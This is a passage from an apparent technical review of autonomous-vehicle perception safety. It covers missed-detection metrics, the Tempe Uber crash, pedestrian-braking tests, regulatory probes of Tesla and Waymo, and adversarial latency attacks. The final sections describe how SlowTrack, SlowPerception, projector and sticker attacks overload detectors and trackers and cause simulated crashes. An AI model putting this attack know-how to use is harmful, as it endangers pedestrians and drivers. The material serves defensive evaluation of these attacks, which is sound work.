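| 12 | 0.8 s | Stops 0.1 m short |
| 15 | 0.9 s | Hits at about 15 km/h |
| 20 | 1.07 s | Hits at about 26 km/h |
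| 30 | 1.4 s | Hits at about 39 km/h |
| 42 or more | 1.8 s or more | Hits at 50 km/h, without having braked |

Late and missed detections differ only in degree. The car can still stop if the detector misses up to 12 frames. From then until the 41st missed frame, a detection can still reduce the impact speed, and after that it makes no difference whether the detector ever finds the pedestrian. Under the same conditions, the car can still stop after 60 missed frames at 30 km/h, but at 60 km/h the detector can't miss any.

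A pipeline that processes ten frames a second can tolerate only four misses in the 50 km/h case. A faster camera gives the detector more attempts in the same time, but the extra attempts help less than the independence formula predicts, because images taken 33 ms apart are even more alike than images taken 100 ms apart.

### Which misses matter

Average recall also counts every road user equally, including those the car could not hit. In *Risk Ranked Recall*, Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021) sort objects into three groups and calculate recall for each. The time horizon is how long the car needs for an emergency stop, about 2 s at 50 km/h.

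- An object poses an imminent risk if it and the car would collide within that time by keeping their present speed and direction.
- It poses a potential risk if the two could collide when each is free to accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 7.5 m/s².
- All other objects form the third group.

The matching rule also differs from the usual one. A detection counts if the predicted box covers at least 80% of the true one, whatever class the detector assigns. One box around two pedestrians is acceptable, and so is a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist, because the car has to avoid them either way.

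Bansal and colleagues applied the method to 24 sequences of real driving with 27,973 labelled objects. Only 952 of these (3.4%) posed a potential risk, and none posed an imminent one. A detector that missed all 952 and found everything else would have a recall of 96.6%. The lack of imminent risks is a limitation of the data, because ordinary driving rarely contains the situations that matter most. Bansal and colleagues recommend adding simulated situations.

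In tests of three detectors, recall for the potential-risk group depended less on image resolution than ordinary recall did. Dangerous objects tend to be close and therefore large in the image. One detector needs 44% as much time per frame at its lowest resolution as at its highest, so a fast, low-resolution detector could be a useful safety backup even if its average recall is poor.

Risk ranking treats each frame separately, so it does not distinguish ten scattered misses from ten in a row. Salay and colleagues go further in the stopped-car case by tying the metric to a particular crash. They count only misses of the car directly ahead, measure them separately for ordinary and crowded scenes, and then examine how many misses it takes to cause a collision. Similarly, Salvi and colleagues count a miss as hazardous only if the object lies in a region of interest in front of the car.

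Errors in position and speed can be dangerous in the same way as misses. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which links perception errors to collision rates, separates errors that make a dangerous situation look safe from those that make a safe one look dangerous. The first kind is the dangerous one, and it includes missing a vehicle ahead or placing it too far away. Detecting a vehicle that does not exist, or placing one too close, leads to unnecessary braking.

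### The cost of a lower threshold

Lowering the detector's confidence threshold is the simplest way to reduce misses. It can break up runs of missed detections for a half-hidden pedestrian, but it does not help when a pedestrian's confidence score is close to zero in every frame.

A detector tuned to miss fewer objects also makes more false detections. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that these often make automated cars stop or swerve for phantom objects. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If only one frame in 10,000 had a false box in the car's path, there would be about 11 an hour, far too many for a system that brakes each time.

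Requiring several consecutive detections before braking removes most isolated false boxes, but waiting for five frames takes 0.17 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. A reflection that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so it can still pass the confirmation test. Some trackers use two confidence thresholds, a high one to start a track and a low one to continue it, so that weak detections can keep a known pedestrian on the list but can't add a new one.

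Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with high risk-ranked recall and many false detections is still safe, though it may be impossible to drive. This is doubtful in traffic, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can be hit from behind. Drivers may also switch off a system that brakes too often.

Test driving makes it harder to judge the balance between false detections and misses. *Failing to Learn* notes that test drivers easily notice false detections because the car reacts to them. A miss usually has no visible effect, so developers who rely on drivers' reports will hear far more about false detections than about misses.

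### From a risk target to a detector requirement

Engineers can work out the recall a detector needs from the accident rate they are willing to accept. Pai does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the detector to overlook a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. As the aircraft approaches, the system has time to examine 12 images. It confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six, so it fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more.

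If the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of seven or more misses in 12, which stays within the target if the miss rate per image is at most 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, or a recall of at least 90%. By a deliberately cautious formula, it takes about 26,400 independent test images to show that the true miss rate lies within the remaining margin. Frames from one video of the same sign would not count as independent.

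Pai accepts that consecutive images are correlated but argues that independence can be assumed when setting the requirement, though not when checking that the finished system meets it. At 90% recall, independent misses give a failure probability of about 0.005%, a quarter of the target. If each miss makes the next miss 80% likely, as in the earlier example, the probability is about 5.7%, nearly 300 times the target. A detector could thus meet the recall requirement and still fail the safety target, and only a test on whole approaches would reveal it. Pai's requirements also leave out false detections, which he plans to add later.

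Salay and colleagues apply the same top-down logic to cars. For each situation, they multiply the chance of meeting it, the chance of a dangerous sequence of misses, and the chance that this sequence ends in a crash. The sum over all situations has to stay within the total risk allowed for the detector, so a designer can see which situation contributes the most risk.

### Late detection at intersections

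In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) estimate how late detection affects a car's accident risk over thousands of hours. Their simulated car moves at random between eight states: at an intersection or on open road, faster or slower than 15 m/s (54 km/h), and with or without a hazard that requires braking. The rates at which it changes state come from recordings of human drivers. The car either detects a hazard at once or overlooks it for a while, which can end in an accident.

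On average, the car fails to detect a hazard for 0.8 s in fast driving on open road, 1.6 s in fast driving at intersections and 2.9 s in slow driving at intersections. At 15 m/s, a car travels 24 metres during a 1.6 s delay.

In one set of simulations, the car overlooks one hazard in 1,000 and its driving decisions are otherwise perfect. After 9,100 hours, about 25 years of driving for an hour a day, the probability of a serious accident is 0.1% and the probability of a minor one is 0.12%. If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, both probabilities are about a tenth as high. Misses during fast driving on open road contribute most to serious accidents, followed by misses during fast driving at intersections. Misses during slow driving at intersections contribute most to minor accidents. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers improve perception in that order.

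They also find that errors in driving decisions have a much greater effect than errors in perception, but two of their assumptions may understate the importance of perception. They describe their perception failure rates as "likely very optimistic", and in their simulations no accident can happen while the car is still overlooking the hazard.

The model also covers only collisions between cars, and it counts any accident below 54 km/h as minor. That is reasonable for people inside a car, but pedestrians can be seriously injured at much lower speeds. If the model included pedestrians, it would count many of its minor accidents at intersections as serious, and slow driving at intersections, where the car overlooks hazards for longest, would become a higher priority.

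## Missed pedestrians and red lights on the road, without an attacker

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop well short of her, but did not begin to brake for her until 0.2 seconds before the impact. The simulated cars of Popov and colleagues, by contrast, either recognised the hazard at once or overlooked it.

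### The Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's cameras, radar and LiDAR, was driving itself at about 71 km/h with an operator behind the wheel.

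| Time before impact | Software's label and prediction | Car's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects her as a vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 s | LiDAR detects an unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle, standing still | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Label switches several times between vehicle and unknown | None |
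| 2.6 s | Bicycle, standing still | None |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, standing partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Can no longer steer around it; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |
| 0 s | | Hits her at about 63 km/h |

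The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Each time the label changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as stationary. It therefore never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It also never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

At 71 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² has to start at least 1.4 s before the collision point to stop in time. Uber's software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle more than a second before that deadline. By 1.2 s before impact it was too late to stop, but full braking would have cut the impact speed to a little under 30 km/h. On the injury curve by Monfort and Mueller, that reduction lowers an average pedestrian's risk of death from about 30% to below 1%.

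Uber had added the one-second pause because the software often reported hazards that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision when the pause ended, the software was designed to give an alert and slow the car gently instead of braking hard. The operator was looking at a phone and braked 0.7 s after the impact.

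Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 16 km/h in the other three. These are a manufacturer's simulations of its own product, but they suggest that a production system of the time could have done better than the experimental one.

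The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. In engineering terms, perception and planning both failed. Recall would barely reflect the perception failure, because the LiDAR software detected some object at Herzberg's position for most of the approach. The risk-ranked recall of Bansal and colleagues would not reflect it either, because it does not take labels into account. The label mattered in Tempe because the tracker's stored history of an object depended on it.

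### Pedestrian braking on a test track

Production cars have since improved at the task. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 models of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3 for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Each car drove at 40 km/h on dry asphalt towards an adult dummy crossing at walking pace, timed so that the middle of the bumper would hit the dummy unless the car braked. The driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second of the car's warning and never touched the brake. In the night tests, the cars used low beams and there was no street lighting. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers of a road worker.

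The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

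In AAA's 2019 night tests, earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in all 16 runs without giving a single warning.

By day, the Honda began braking about 1.04 s before the collision point. At night, it did not react in two runs with ordinary clothes, and in the other three it began braking 0.14 to 0.5 s later than by day. At 40 km/h, even a car braking at a full 1 g must start almost 0.6 s before the collision point to stop in time. The Honda stopped short when it began braking 0.90 and 0.77 s before that point, and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h when it began 0.53 s before.

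Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on how hard it brakes as well as when it detects them. The Malibu began braking 0.80 s ahead in one night run and 0.79 s ahead in the next. It hit the dummy at 35 km/h in the first run because it braked much less hard than in the second, when it stopped 1.2 metres short.

The Tesla's daytime score overstates how well it performed. With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the car warned the driver every time but never applied the brakes. It slowed only because the driver lifted off the accelerator, which makes an electric car's motor brake gently. That deceleration, about 0.2 g, is too weak to stop a car from 40 km/h within the 25 to 27 metres that remained at the warning. In the three runs counted as avoided collisions, the dummy had probably just walked clear, since the car missed it by 14 to 22 centimetres.

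High-visibility clothing barely changed the night-time total, but its effect differed between cars. With it, the Malibu did better, while the Honda gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed in all five runs. AAA did only five runs per condition and tested one speed and one crossing. Still, the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, had already reported in January 2025 that some systems were less likely to recognise people in such clothing, which police officers and road workers wear because they have to stand in traffic.

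### Pedestrian braking in real traffic

Real crashes are a harder test of pedestrian braking than a dummy on a dry track. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, cites an IIHS estimate that pedestrian braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. The estimate comes from a 2022 study comparing police-reported crash rates of cars with and without the system. Cars with the system had crash rates 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower in the dark on lit roads, but the study found no difference on unlit roads at night.

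The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool their data with NHTSA, reported a smaller effect in 2025, with 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists. Both estimates describe cars already on the road, many with older systems. AAA's results suggest that newer cars should do better on unlit roads, though the improvement will depend heavily on the model.

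Pedestrian detection matters most in the dark, where 77% of pedestrian deaths but only about half of pedestrian injuries happen, according to NHTSA. A system that works only in daylight can prevent many crashes but few deaths.

The 2024 rule requires every new car and light truck to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. In NHTSA's tests, the car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 100 km/h, and the pedestrian dummy in both daylight and darkness. The rule also covers false braking and requires a dashboard warning when a malfunction disables the system. NHTSA expects it to save at least 362 lives a year. As published, the rule requires manufacturers to comply by 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in January 2025.

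Three of the four cars AAA tested in the dark at only 40 km/h hit the dummy at least once when it wore ordinary clothes. These cars would need to be considerably more consistent to meet a no-contact requirement.

### Teslas at red lights

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD on 7 October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incident reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. The reports cover wrong-way driving and turns from the wrong lane as well as red-light violations.

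In six of the crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an intersection on red and collided with another vehicle. Four of these caused injuries. Another 18 complaints and one media report describe cars that failed to stop, failed to stay stopped, or showed the driver the wrong signal colour.

A wrong colour on the display suggests a perception error. The cause is less clear when cars came to a complete stop and then entered the intersection. They may have detected the red light and then mistaken another lane's green for their own, or the planner may have moved the car forward despite a correct reading. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a fixed cause such as the signal layout or the map, since random misses would be spread across many places. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action at that intersection.

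By December the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla for a timeline of each crash beginning 30 seconds before the violation. Tesla has to state how the software classified the signal, whether that was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and, separately, what the car planned to do. The answers should distinguish perception errors from planning errors. NHTSA also asks for the miles driven with FSD engaged, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Neither document assigns a cause.

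The evidence points more directly to perception in a second investigation, in which NHTSA has been examining FSD in sun glare, fog and other poor visibility since October 2024. According to NHTSA, the system fails to detect that its cameras are degraded and so does not warn the driver properly. The agency counts nine such crashes, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

The agency upgraded this case in 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the case covers 3.2 million cars and is the third concurrent FSD investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows the agency was still collecting evidence in July.

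Public crash data can lack the detail needed to establish a cause. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed the 82-year-old driver of another car. Local reports did not mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a partly redacted federal report in which Tesla confirmed that its driver-assistance system had been engaged. "Engaged" can mean FSD or the simpler Autopilot, and it covers any use within 30 seconds of the impact. The report therefore does not show whether the software missed the sign, detected it but did not stop, or was never designed to stop for it.

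### Waymo cars and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's driverless cars have repeatedly stopped and then driven on too early. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses, and a software release in August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. After that release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software had determined that the car was in the way.

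By this account, the cars had detected the bus, and the fault was in prediction and planning. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and reported 12 citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers. The Austin school district still reported five more incidents that month, and its count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026).

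One of the later incidents had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a question to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

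On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). If that is true, its recent record may be better than the totals suggest, but violations that go undetected do not lead to citations.

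Later that month, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An officer's hand signal, like a bus's stop arm, can require a car to wait even when the road ahead looks clear.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

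These cases show that driverless cars make mistakes, but not whether they hit more people than human drivers do. Waymo does much better than human drivers on the available figures. The company said its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was a twelfth of the human rate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the same ratio as a 92% reduction.

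The 92% figure also appears in a 2025 study by Waymo staff, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. They compared the company's reported crashes with human crash data from the same cities and adjusted for crashes that people never report. An independent analysis by the news site Ars Technica, cited by BGR, found that human drivers caused the vast majority of Waymo's reported accidents.

The comparison comes from the company that benefits from it, and the result depends on the human benchmark, but no plausible error in the benchmark would remove a twelvefold gap. Waymo's mileage is too low for a confident comparison of pedestrian deaths. US drivers kill about 7,300 pedestrians a year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles, or one for every 440 million miles. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and an average human fleet would probably not have killed a pedestrian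 over that distance either. City streets have more pedestrians than the average road, which makes the expected number of deaths somewhat higher, but still too low.

Crash rates also leave out violations that don't lead to a crash. None of the school-bus incidents in Waymo's recall report was a collision, so they do not affect its injury rate. The figures also describe a car that combines cameras, LiDAR and radar, with human assistants on call, so they provide little evidence about a car that relies on cameras alone or a single camera on a pole.

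On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. According to Waymo, the car braked from 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before contact. Using a model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. This comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 27 km/h before braking, but a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time might have been going more slowly. NHTSA opened an investigation.

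### No recorded crash from deliberate interference

No crash on a public road appears to have been publicly attributed to deliberate interference with a car's perception. The NTSB and NHTSA documents on the Tesla and Waymo cases do not mention such interference, and the NTSB traced the Tempe crash to the software's design and the people involved. Crashes caused by such attacks are known only from simulations and controlled tests.

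Ordinary failures account for the crashes that investigators have explained, which is good evidence that attacks are not a common cause of crashes today. It is weaker evidence that no attack has ever happened. An attack that hid a pedestrian for two seconds would leave much the same trace as an ordinary failure to detect them, and investigators could tell the two apart only if the car had kept the camera images and the detector's output. The carmaker usually holds those records, and the public version of a crash report can omit the description of what happened.

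## Attacks that slow or desynchronise a vehicle's perception

In several simulations, attacks on a car's perception lead to a collision in nearly every run. In a latency attack, the attacker uses an input that takes the car's computer much longer to process than an ordinary scene. In a desynchronisation attack, the car combines camera and LiDAR data from different moments, although processing takes no longer than usual. In both cases, the car acts on outdated information about the scene.

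### Why extra objects mean extra work

The neural network in a typical detector does the same amount of arithmetic for an empty road as for a crowded one, because its input image is always the same size, but the steps after the network take longer when it reports more objects.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes an object detector's duplicate boxes, compares boxes in pairs. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, from 4,950 for 100 boxes to about 50 million for 10,000. The running time usually grows far more slowly, because graphics chips compare many pairs at once.

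*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026), a survey, describes an attack called Groundswell that raised the number of boxes entering non-maximum suppression (NMS) from 101 to about 19,000. Detection as a whole slowed only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, and a car at 50 km/h travels less than 40 centimetres in the extra time. The attack also cut recall of real objects to 18%, which is much more dangerous to a pedestrian than the delay.

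The tracker is easier to overload. It scores every possible match between existing tracks and new detections, so 20 tracks and 20 detections make 400 pairs. It also keeps lost tracks for a while, including those of objects that never existed. Even when detection software limits its output to 300 boxes per frame, as it often does, a tracker that holds lost tracks for 30 frames can build up to 9,000 tracks.

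According to the survey, an attack called SlowTrack raised the average number of stored tracks from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 ms per frame on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots.

### Crash rates in simulation

The best-known crash figures date from 2023 and 2024, so they describe older detectors and hardware. In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the detector and the tracker together, whereas earlier latency attacks targeted only the detector. They altered recorded video, measured how much the changes slowed four pipelines, and then added modelled delays to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. They tested two scenarios, one in which another vehicle changes lanes and one in which two vehicles meet at an intersection with a stop sign. The simulated car never crashed without an attack.

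The table compares SlowTrack with Overload, the stronger of the two earlier attacks in the study. The delays are processing times on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and each crash count covers ten runs of both scenarios.

| Tracker in the pipeline | Time per frame, SlowTrack | Crashes, SlowTrack | Time per frame, Overload | Crashes, Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 1,082 ms | 19 of 20 | 411 ms | 7 of 20 |
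| FairMOT | 1,731 ms | 20 of 20 | 914 ms | 8 of 20 |
| ByteTrack | 621 ms | 17 of 20 | 427 ms | 8 of 20 |
| BoT-SORT | 4,101 ms | 20 of 20 | 3,195 ms | 10 of 20 |

The SlowTrack paper reports crashes in 76 of 80 runs (95%), although its introduction gives the rate as 70%. The comparison figure of about 30% is the average of the rates for Overload (41%) and an older attack, Phantom Sponges (20%).

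The car crashed more often under the attack with the shorter published delay. Under Overload, the BoT-SORT pipeline took more than 3 s per frame and the car crashed in half the runs. Under SlowTrack, the ByteTrack pipeline took 0.6 s per frame and the car crashed in 17 of 20. Ma and colleagues timed the pipelines on recorded video, so the delays in the simulator may have differed. The experiment is good evidence that delays of this size can cause crashes, but weaker evidence for how much more dangerous SlowTrack is than Overload.

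SlowTrack also assumes that the attacker can change the whole camera image, including the sky. A year later, much of the same team dropped that assumption in *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used a projector to cast patterns onto surfaces near the car. An attacker could do this from another vehicle or a drone. The average delay was 2.5 s across several perception systems, scenes and computers.

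In two driving simulators, the SlowPerception attack caused a failure, such as a collision or driving through a stop sign, in 97% of cases on average. The earlier attacks used for comparison never caused one. Under physical conditions, SlowPerception caused about nine times as much delay as SlowTrack, which implies a delay of roughly 0.3 s for SlowTrack. SlowTrack had a 95% crash rate when it could change every pixel, but it lost most of its effect when it had to work through light and a lens.

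Muller, Song and colleagues (2025) developed another projector attack, DetStorm, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. DetStorm caused delays of up to 8.1 s, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues.

The third set of crash figures comes from *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Purdue University and written in 2023. The simulated car used Pix2seq, a detector that outputs its list of objects one item at a time until it produces an end symbol. A longer list takes longer to produce, so an attacker can slow the detector by keeping the list from ending. In the study, the attacker does this with a sticker on the camera or an object at the roadside.

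Pix2seq normally took 0.05 to 0.15 s to process an image, but about 3.2 s under attack. In a 40-second drive, it could process about 400 images without the attack and 12 or 13 with it. The car, which was following another vehicle, crashed in all 40 attacked runs and in none of the normal ones. The car's software tried to compensate for old data by predicting where other vehicles would be if they kept a constant speed, but Chen and colleagues note that such predictions commonly reach only about 2 s ahead, less than the delay.

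The detector's output under attack was wrong as well as late, so the crashes cannot be attributed to delay alone. The result also depends on an unusual detector. Apollo and Autoware typically use detectors such as YOLO, which examine the whole image in one pass and have no list for the attack to lengthen.

### How long a red light looks green

Chen and colleagues also tested the car at a traffic light. Without the attack it stopped at red and moved off at green, but under attack it drove through a red light without slowing down. They give only one example and no rate, but the rate can be roughly estimated from the signal's timing.

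The light was green for 20 s and red for 15 s. If perception lags by 3.2 s, the car detects green for the first 3.2 s of every red phase. A car that arrives at a random moment in the 35-second cycle therefore has about a 9% chance (3.2/35) of detecting green when the light is red. Among cars that arrive on red, the share is about 21% (3.2/15). In another 9% or so of arrivals, the car waits at a light that has already turned green.

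These figures ignore the yellow phase and the car's braking distance. They also assume that the information is always 3.2 s old. If each result stays in use until the next one is ready, its age ranges from 3.2 to 6.4 s, with an average of 4.8 s, and the share of arrivals with a false green rises from 9% to about 14%.

A yellow phase lowers the risk again. If the light shows yellow for 3.5 s before red, a car with a constant lag of 3.2 s detects yellow 0.3 s before the light turns red. At 50 km/h, a car that is then 4 to 14 metres from the stop line can neither stop in front of it, even with hard braking, nor cross it before red, so it enters the intersection up to 0.7 s after the light turns red. If the information is 6.4 s old, the car can still detect green 2.9 s into the red phase. By then, a pedestrian with a green signal may be well into the road.

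### From a slower stage to a slower system

Attack papers often quote the slowdown of one stage, which can be far larger than the slowdown of the whole pipeline. Suppose a pipeline normally takes a time T, and one stage takes a share f of it. If an attack makes that stage A times slower, the stage takes f·A·T while the rest still takes (1 − f)·T. Adding the two and dividing by T gives

total factor = 1 + f·(A − 1)

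SlowTrack increased tracking time by 453.8 times its normal value on average, but the time of the whole pipeline by only 28.4 times. These increases correspond to A − 1 and the total factor minus 1, so dividing 28.4 by 453.8 gives f, the share of the pipeline's time that tracking normally takes, as about 6%. Because this share is small, the tracker has to become several hundred times slower for the pipeline to become about 30 times slower.

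The average covers pipelines with very different shares. The same division on the RTX 2080 Ti gives about 2% for FairMOT on one set of videos and 43% for BoT-SORT on another. These shares are rough because the attack also slows NMS a little.

The formula also shows when an attack makes the pipeline miss a deadline D. The total time, T·(1 + f·(A − 1)), has to exceed D, which means

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

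The table gives this threshold for a pipeline that normally takes 30 ms. The 33 ms deadline is the time between frames, and 100 ms is the usual limit for perception. The 300 ms row comes from the example of a pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, where 0.45 s is available in total and the brakes take 0.15 s of it, leaving 300 ms.

| Deadline | Slowdown needed if the stage takes 6% of the time | Slowdown needed if it takes 50% |
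|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | 2.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 100 ms | 40 times | 5.7 times |
| 300 ms | 151 times | 19 times |

An attacker can make a perception pipeline drop frames fairly easily, but needs a slowdown about 15 to 60 times larger to use up the time the car has to stop. Missed frame deadlines alone are therefore weak evidence of collision risk. A faster computer raises the threshold by reducing the processing time T, while higher speeds lower it by reducing D, the time available to stop.

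The formula assumes that the stages run one after another. In some systems, the detector starts on the next image while the tracker is still working on the last one. Slowing the tracker then adds little delay until it takes longer than the detector, at which point the tracker limits the speed of the whole pipeline.

A detector can output only a limited number of boxes, which limits how much an attack can slow the pipeline. If the pipeline still meets its deadline at the maximum number of boxes, no attack on that stage can make it miss the deadline.

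### Tests under realistic conditions

The strongest criticism of latency attacks rests on the ceiling. *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), by Monteuuis and colleagues, presents a framework called EVADE for judging whether an attack is practical, and applies it to published attacks on NMS. The attacks did not produce the slowdowns their developers claimed, and the rest of the system could tolerate the added time. The paper concludes that these attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form.

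According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the evaluation covered four attacks, seven hardware platforms and 15 models from the YOLO family. An attack designed for one YOLO version or size did not work on another, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the car runs. Two of the attacks use a single pattern for every image, and these patterns failed even on a different set of driving images. The attacks still worked when the same model was converted to another file format.

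EVADE bases its conclusion about hardware on the number of boxes a model can pass to NMS, which is at most 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. On a GPU, NMS can process either number within a budget of 100 to 500 ms. On a CPU, it can take 2 s with YOLOv5's limit but stays under 500 ms with YOLOv8's. These times come from runs with artificial boxes, not from running every attack on every platform, so they are a fair estimate of the longest delay an attack on NMS could cause.

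*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its tests, the Overload attack multiplied execution time by 1.1 to 13.5, even on models converted to TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for speeding up neural networks. At the largest slowdown, a detector that normally takes 10 ms would take 135 ms, which is long enough to miss several frames but less than the 300 ms in the braking example. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An attacker who knows the model can slow a small computer noticeably, but NMS alone rarely slows it enough to cause a crash.

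EVADE tested only attacks on non-maximum suppression (NMS), so it does not refute SlowTrack or SlowPerception, which get most of their delay from the tracker. It also left out DetStorm because the code was not public. Its finding that attacks fail on models other than the one they were designed for probably matters for all three, since each depends on fooling a particular detector.

### Newer detectors and the tracker

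YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR are among the newer detectors that work without NMS. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing NMS prevents attacks from slowing perception. They attacked all three detectors on recorded driving scenes and timed them on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' own running time changed by at most 1%, but the attack made them report nonexistent objects, which slowed the tracker that processes their output.

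The effect depended on how strongly the attack changed the image. With changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, which people do not notice, the pipeline with the ByteTrack tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as usual but never missed its 33 ms deadline. The formula fits these results. In the slowest case the tracker took 2.04 times as long and the whole pipeline 1.47 times, which implies that the tracker normally takes about 45% of the pipeline's running time.

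In a stress test with changes of up to 32 levels, the slowdown reached 13.54 times with another tracker, OC-SORT, and every frame missed the deadline. Even so, 99% of frames took 109 ms or less, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 metres. SlowTrack caused much longer delays, of 0.6 to 4.1 s on a desktop graphics card, because it made the tracker accumulate far more false tracks.

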